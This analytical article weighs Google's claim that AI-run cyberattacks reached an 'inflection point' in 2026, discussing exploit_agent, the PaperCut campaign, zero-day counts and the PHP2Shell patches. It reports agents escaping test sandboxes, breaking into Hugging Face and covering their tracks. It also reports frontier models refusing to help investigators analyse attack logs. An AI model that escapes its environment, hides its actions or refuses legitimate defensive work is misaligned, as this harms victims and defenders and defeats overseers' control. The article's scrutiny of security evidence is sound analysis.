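Google's claim is about speed as well as autonomy. Kelli Vanderlee of GTIG told Information Age that the use of language models in real attacks marks a "critical inflection point for defenders". She said agents now try several ways into a target, fix their own errors and "achieve objectives in seconds and minutes", which "fundamentally alters traditional intrusion dynamics".

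In everyday use, an inflection point is a moment when a trend changes decisively, so identifying one requires measurements from before and after it. The public evidence supports the weaker claims that attackers' use of AI grew quickly in 2026 and that at least one attacker automated a decision people used to make. It does not yet show that the pace of change jumped in the autumn.

One difficulty is that the evidence for speed and the evidence for autonomy come from different attacks, and no published case yet combines a timed attack with proof that nobody was directing it. Otto connected the phrase "critical inflection point" with exploit_agent, which goes from patch to attack unattended. Information Age connected it with the PaperCut campaign. Vanderlee's reference to seconds and minutes fits that campaign better, because GreyNoise timed it and the press accounts of exploit_agent include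 no timings. But the software used in the campaign prompted for permission at least once, and Blackpoint did not consider the campaign evidence of fully autonomous exploitation.

### Why speed could create a real turning point

The best argument for Google's term "inflection point" is that steady improvement by attackers can suddenly expose a defender. Suppose the newspaper always installs a Monday patch on Friday. It is safe if attackers need ten days to turn the patch into a working exploit, and still safe if they need seven or five. Once they need only three, its website is open to attack for a day.

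The step is much less sharp across all organisations, because they patch at different speeds. Those that take months were exposed long before attackers had AI, while those that install updates overnight may still be safe. Defenders in general would reach a turning point only if attackers became faster than a large group of organisations at about the same time.

The same reasoning applies after a break-in. A security team that needs an hour to answer an alarm can stop an intruder who takes a day to reach the important systems, but not one who takes seven minutes, as the PaperCut attacker did at one school.

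Defenders' own tools can also slow them down. Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro described an example in *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece published by TechRadar in August 2026. After a break-in at an AI platform, evidently Hugging Face, staff asked several frontier models to help analyse the attack logs. The models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish the investigation from an attack, so the staff had to switch to a less restricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

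### How a scale turns a slope into a step

A scale with a top level can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose attackers' agents need ten human approvals per intrusion in one quarter, then six, three, one and none in the next four. If Level 5 rules out approvals, the attacks reach it only in the last quarter, even though the drop from one approval to none is the smallest.

That last approval may still matter more than the others, because an agent that needs even one has to wait if its owner is asleep. An analyst would have to show this from the number of victims or the speed of the attacks, since the rating changes even if nothing else does.

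The date of a first sighting also depends on luck. GTIG found exploit_agent because its owner had left a server exposed. If the system was already running in June and its owner had exposed the server then, Google might have announced the turning point in September. Neither Otto nor Riley reported when exploit_agent first ran, so the change may have come months before the November announcement.

Level 5 is also the highest level, so if agents begin to search networks and steal data unattended next year, their attacks will get the same rating as those by an agent that only breaks in. That could be a larger change than the one Google announced.

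### What the zero-day counts show

Google does have some figures that cover a longer period. According to Otto, it counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If the figure of 11 covers January to July, attackers had exploited about 99 zero-days in 2026 by the end of August, slightly more than the roughly 96 in all of 2025.

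August's 22 zero-days are hard to dismiss as chance. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur only about once in 440 months. Zero-days are not independent, though, because attackers often combine several in one attack. Riley reported that the late-August attacks on PaperCut used two together, so one campaign probably supplied two of the 22.

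The high count in August doesn't establish a trend either. Otto's article has no figures for September or October, so we can't tell from it whether August was a spike and the count fell back to 12, or the increase lasted and the count stayed above 20.

Even a lasting rise in the number of zero-days would be weak evidence for the turning point Google announced. The count excludes attacks by exploit_agent, which targets n-days. GTIG thinks n-days may suit language models better, and if attackers agree, AI-run attacks could multiply while the number of zero-days stayed flat.

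The count also does not show who used AI. Google's findings from early September included no case of a fully autonomous system exploiting a zero-day against a real target. As far as Google knew then, people had directed all 22. Some of them may have used a model to help find the flaws, as GTIG believes the criminals in its May case did. Part of the increase could also come from defenders catching more attacks, since a zero-day is counted only when somebody notices the attack, and defenders now use AI to look for attacks too.

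A more useful figure would be the share of the 22 in which investigators found signs of AI. Otto's article does not include one.

### The exploits that followed the PHP patches

The PHP patches of 21 October come closer to a test, because they set off the kind of race exploit_agent was built to win. The two flaws they fixed, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server. PHP powers about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

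Most of the hundreds of purported exploits that Otto described did not work. This is evidence against the idea that anyone with a chatbot can now turn a patch into an attack, but it is weaker evidence about capable attackers. If 300 exploits appeared and 95% failed, 15 would still work, and an attacker needs only one. Also, people who post exploits publicly may want attention, while a criminal with a working exploit has good reason to keep it private.

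By 30 October, the expected wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted", in Whittaker's words. Defenders had reacted quickly, with companies and governments taking hundreds of websites offline on the day of the patches (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Faster exploit writing does not necessarily lead to more victims, at least when a flaw is famous enough for everyone to drop other work. A routine patch for a popular web application is unlikely to get such a response, and exploit_agent was built to compare the code after every such patch.

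Several security companies saw exploitation attempts before PHP released the patches, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). Amazon recorded one on 17 October, four days before the release, but could not tell whether it would have worked, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). A system that compares code before and after a patch could not have produced that attempt unless the fix was already visible somewhere, so other methods remain important.

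The history of the flaws is better evidence of a change than the many failed exploits. One flaw dates back to a 2024 security audit. PHP's developers knew of no way to use it to run code, disagreed about how to fix it, and let the work stall. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to help build working exploits, which turned the neglected bug into a dangerous attack. But skilled people led that work, and they reported the flaws to PHP's maintainers instead of attacking anyone.

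*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, including one that an incomplete October fix had left open. Each new round of patches gives a system like exploit_agent more code to compare.

### Earlier turning points

November 2026 was not the first time Google had announced an important change in how attackers use AI.

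| Date | What Google reported | How Google described it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Malware that calls a language model while running | A "significant step", though "still nascent" |
| February 2026 | Attackers planning agents of their own | "Beginning to show interest" |
| May 2026 | A zero-day exploit developed with AI | Part of a move to "industrial-scale" use |
| September 2026 | Credential theft by AI agents | A "critical evolution" in methods |
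| October 2026 | Intrusions using ARTEX and similar frameworks | A "new paradigm" |
| November 2026 | Flaws found and exploited with no human in the loop | A "critical inflection point" |

The claims concern different things, so they do not contradict one another. Together they describe a fairly clear progression, from malware that requests code from a model to a system that chooses a flaw and attacks it. But a major announcement almost every quarter is at least as consistent with rapid, continuous change as with a single inflection point.

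GTIG took much the same view in September, when it said the trend was still developing gradually and not through "a single dramatic leap", as SecurityBrief Asia put it. Analysts can reasonably change their minds in ten weeks if they find something like exploit_agent, but one new system is limited evidence that the trend itself had changed.

The September credential theft, which took under six hours, also looks closer to the November case than Google's labels suggest. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a financially motivated attacker who used a coding chatbot and a simple prompt, among other things, to set up an autonomous multi-agent attack framework. GTIG's comment about a "critical evolution", which SecurityBrief US quoted, probably refers to the same operation. GTIG did not count it as fully autonomous, but the accounts do not explain what the person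 was still doing.

If there was a sharp change, the wording of Google's reports suggests it came earlier, between February and May. In February, Google reported that attackers were only beginning to take an interest in building agents. By May, it was describing agentic tools that a suspected Chinese group had already used against real companies. The comparison is rough because Google never defined "interest" or "industrial-scale" precisely enough to measure the difference between them.

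Several of the firsts were attempts rather than successes. PROMPTFLUX, one of the programs in the November 2025 issue, could not yet compromise a device. The attackers behind the May zero-day made mistakes that probably reduced its chances of working on a large scale, according to SecurityBrief UK. PROMPTSTEAL is an exception, since Russian hackers had used it in a live operation. Google published no count of successful attacks for exploit_agent.

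### The case for continuity

John Hultquist, GTIG's own chief analyst, made the main argument against a dramatic reading of the evidence when he said that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws. In the statement Matthews quoted, he added that most attackers are working faster and on a larger scale rather than using "new groundbreaking methods".

If Hultquist is right, the old defences still work and only need to be in place sooner. A newspaper that has patched a flaw is safe from exploits for it, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

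Defenders also faced tight deadlines before AI agents existed. In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, attackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, within hours of its disclosure. A fast attack in 2026 is therefore not new in itself. AI would make a difference if the same speed became normal for minor flaws that never make the news, because human experts don't have time to write an exploit for each one.

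The PaperCut case suggests that this could happen. According to Riley, the security company Huntress and other researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure. The attacker GreyNoise tracked began about three days later and then needed less than four hours to break into a real server. Most of the delay came from the attacker's late start, which a system that continuously watches for patches would eliminate.

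Attacks can reach a turning point in speed while their methods stay the same, so Vanderlee and Hultquist may differ only in emphasis. A reader who hears only "inflection point" may look for new kinds of defence when the most useful response is to install updates faster.

### What outside researchers think

Few independent researchers appear in the coverage, and Otto, Matthews and Mancini quoted none on Google's claim. Information Age quoted Craig Costello, a Queensland computer scientist, who agreed that such attacks could leave organisations less time to respond. He did not call November an inflection point, and he referred to an "attempted break-in", which leaves it unclear how well the system worked. Google could answer that a system which tries every patch against every unpatched site will matter even if most attempts fail.

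Werner disagrees with Google about the date. Almost three months before Google's announcement, he argued that AI had already crossed the threshold in the summer, when an agent broke into an AI platform with no operator typing commands. GTIG would probably reply that no attacker was behind that agent.

Blackpoint's caution about the PaperCut campaign also weakens the claim of an inflection point, because that campaign is the best public evidence of speed. Blackpoint and GreyNoise disagree over how much the agents did. That matters for a rating, but less for the victims, who had the same few minutes to react either way.

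### Was exploit_agent the first?

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the strongest challenge to Google's claim of a "first". OpenAI had loosened its models' usual safeguards to test how well they could hack. Werner wrote in TechRadar that an agent escaped from the test environment, found a real target and broke in. It then gained further privileges, moved between internal systems and carried out thousands of actions before anyone stopped it. Mancini wrote that the models also covered their tracks.

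Google's models entered three companies' systems during tests. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) attributed this to the same defects in test environments that had caused problems for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

If "the first cyberattack run end to end by AI" means the first break-in an AI system carried out without a person directing it, the Hugging Face break-in came four months before Google's announcement. The agent in that attack also went further into its victim's network than exploit_agent is publicly known to have gone.

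Google's wording avoids the problem. Otto quoted Google as claiming that "threat actors" had automated discovery and exploitation for the first time, and Vanderlee also spoke of a threat actor. That term excludes OpenAI's testers, who were not trying to attack Hugging Face. The claim can stand if it is limited to threat actors, but many headlines omitted that qualification.

It is less clear whether the scale covers such incidents. Mancini's wording for Level 5 requires at least one human operator. Someone at OpenAI started the test and set its goal, which might be enough, although that person did not choose Hugging Face or know that the agent was attacking it. If the operator has to be an attacker, the incident gets no level. That would be strange for a scale of autonomy, because an agent that picks its own target is acting more independently than one given a target.

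There are practical reasons to exclude accidents. Fixing a badly built test environment is different from stopping a criminal, and a company can answer for its tests in court. OpenAI may have to, because California's attorney general has sued it over the breach, accusing it of disregarding public safety. OpenAI pointed in response to the technical report it had published on the incident.

The summer incidents are still important evidence on whether there was an inflection point, because they showed by July that models could carry out most of an intrusion unaided. In November, Google found that an attacker had put part of this ability to use. Criminal adoption therefore followed the capability within about four months, possibly less. The two cases are not equivalent, because OpenAI's models ran with loosened safeguards, while criminals have to get past the safeguards of commercial models or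 run weaker models on their own machines.

### Google's commercial interest

On the day of the announcement, Google published a companion post promoting AI Threat Defense, which uses Gemini and other models to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. Hultquist declared the era of autonomous attacks and said in the same statement that defenders would have to "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind.

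The announcement's claim that exploit_agent compares patches and runs exploits automatically is a factual finding about code, and Google would risk its reputation by inventing it. The phrase "critical inflection point" expresses a judgement, which needs more outside support because no published test could prove it wrong and it helps sell the product.

Google also published some information that weakens a sales pitch for its security services. It acknowledged that the new tools are noisy and that some AI-generated exploits fail, and its chief analyst stressed ordinary unpatched flaws. In September, when Google already sold these services, GTIG reported that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target.

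Google has a smaller stake in how "first" is defined. Limiting the claim to threat actors leaves out the break-ins by Google's own models. GTIG's job is to track threat actors, which is enough to explain the limit, but the limit is also convenient for Google.

Companies that sell protection, such as Trend Micro, GreyNoise and Blackpoint, hold most of the data on intrusions, so ignoring them all would leave very little evidence. Google would gain more credibility by publishing the scale's definitions and the number of cases at each level than by adding a disclaimer about its products.

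### Measurements that would show an inflection

The most direct measurement is the share of intrusions at each level over time. Mandiant investigates many break-ins every year, so Google could rate a random sample each quarter using the same definitions. This invented example shows the share of intrusions at Level 5 in two scenarios.

| Quarter | Steady growth | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
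| 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 6% |
| 5 | 5% | 18% |

In either case, investigators might notice their first Level 5 attack in the fourth quarter and announce it in the same words, so only the series of percentages can distinguish the two cases.

The sample would have to be large. A rise from 2% to 4% could easily be chance in a sample of 200 intrusions, where it means eight cases instead of four, but almost certainly not in a sample of 2,000, where it means 80 instead of 40. Investigators would also have to record human approvals, because Anthropic found that the standard catalogue of attack techniques has no place for them. Google expects autonomous tools to become harder to detect, so the measured share could fall while the true share rose.

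Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts as well as the number of victims. An agent that fails 99 times in 100 but attacks 10,000 websites breaks into 100 of them, while a skilled person who succeeds once in every four attempts and has time for 40 breaks into ten. Success should also be measured at the later stages of an intrusion. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker compromised at least 440 servers and gained full control of the network at 12 of them, or less than 3%. If that proportion rose to 30% in similar campaigns, agents would have become much better at the part of an intrusion where most of them now fail.

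The time from patch to attack should cover all patched flaws, including the many that nobody ever exploits, because counting only a few famous cases such as PHP2Shell would make attackers look faster than they usually are. Google could then compare this time with how long organisations take to install each patch. If the typical attack used to come ten days after a patch and the typical organisation takes four days to install it, the turning point for defenders would be the quarter in which the typical time to attack fell below four days.
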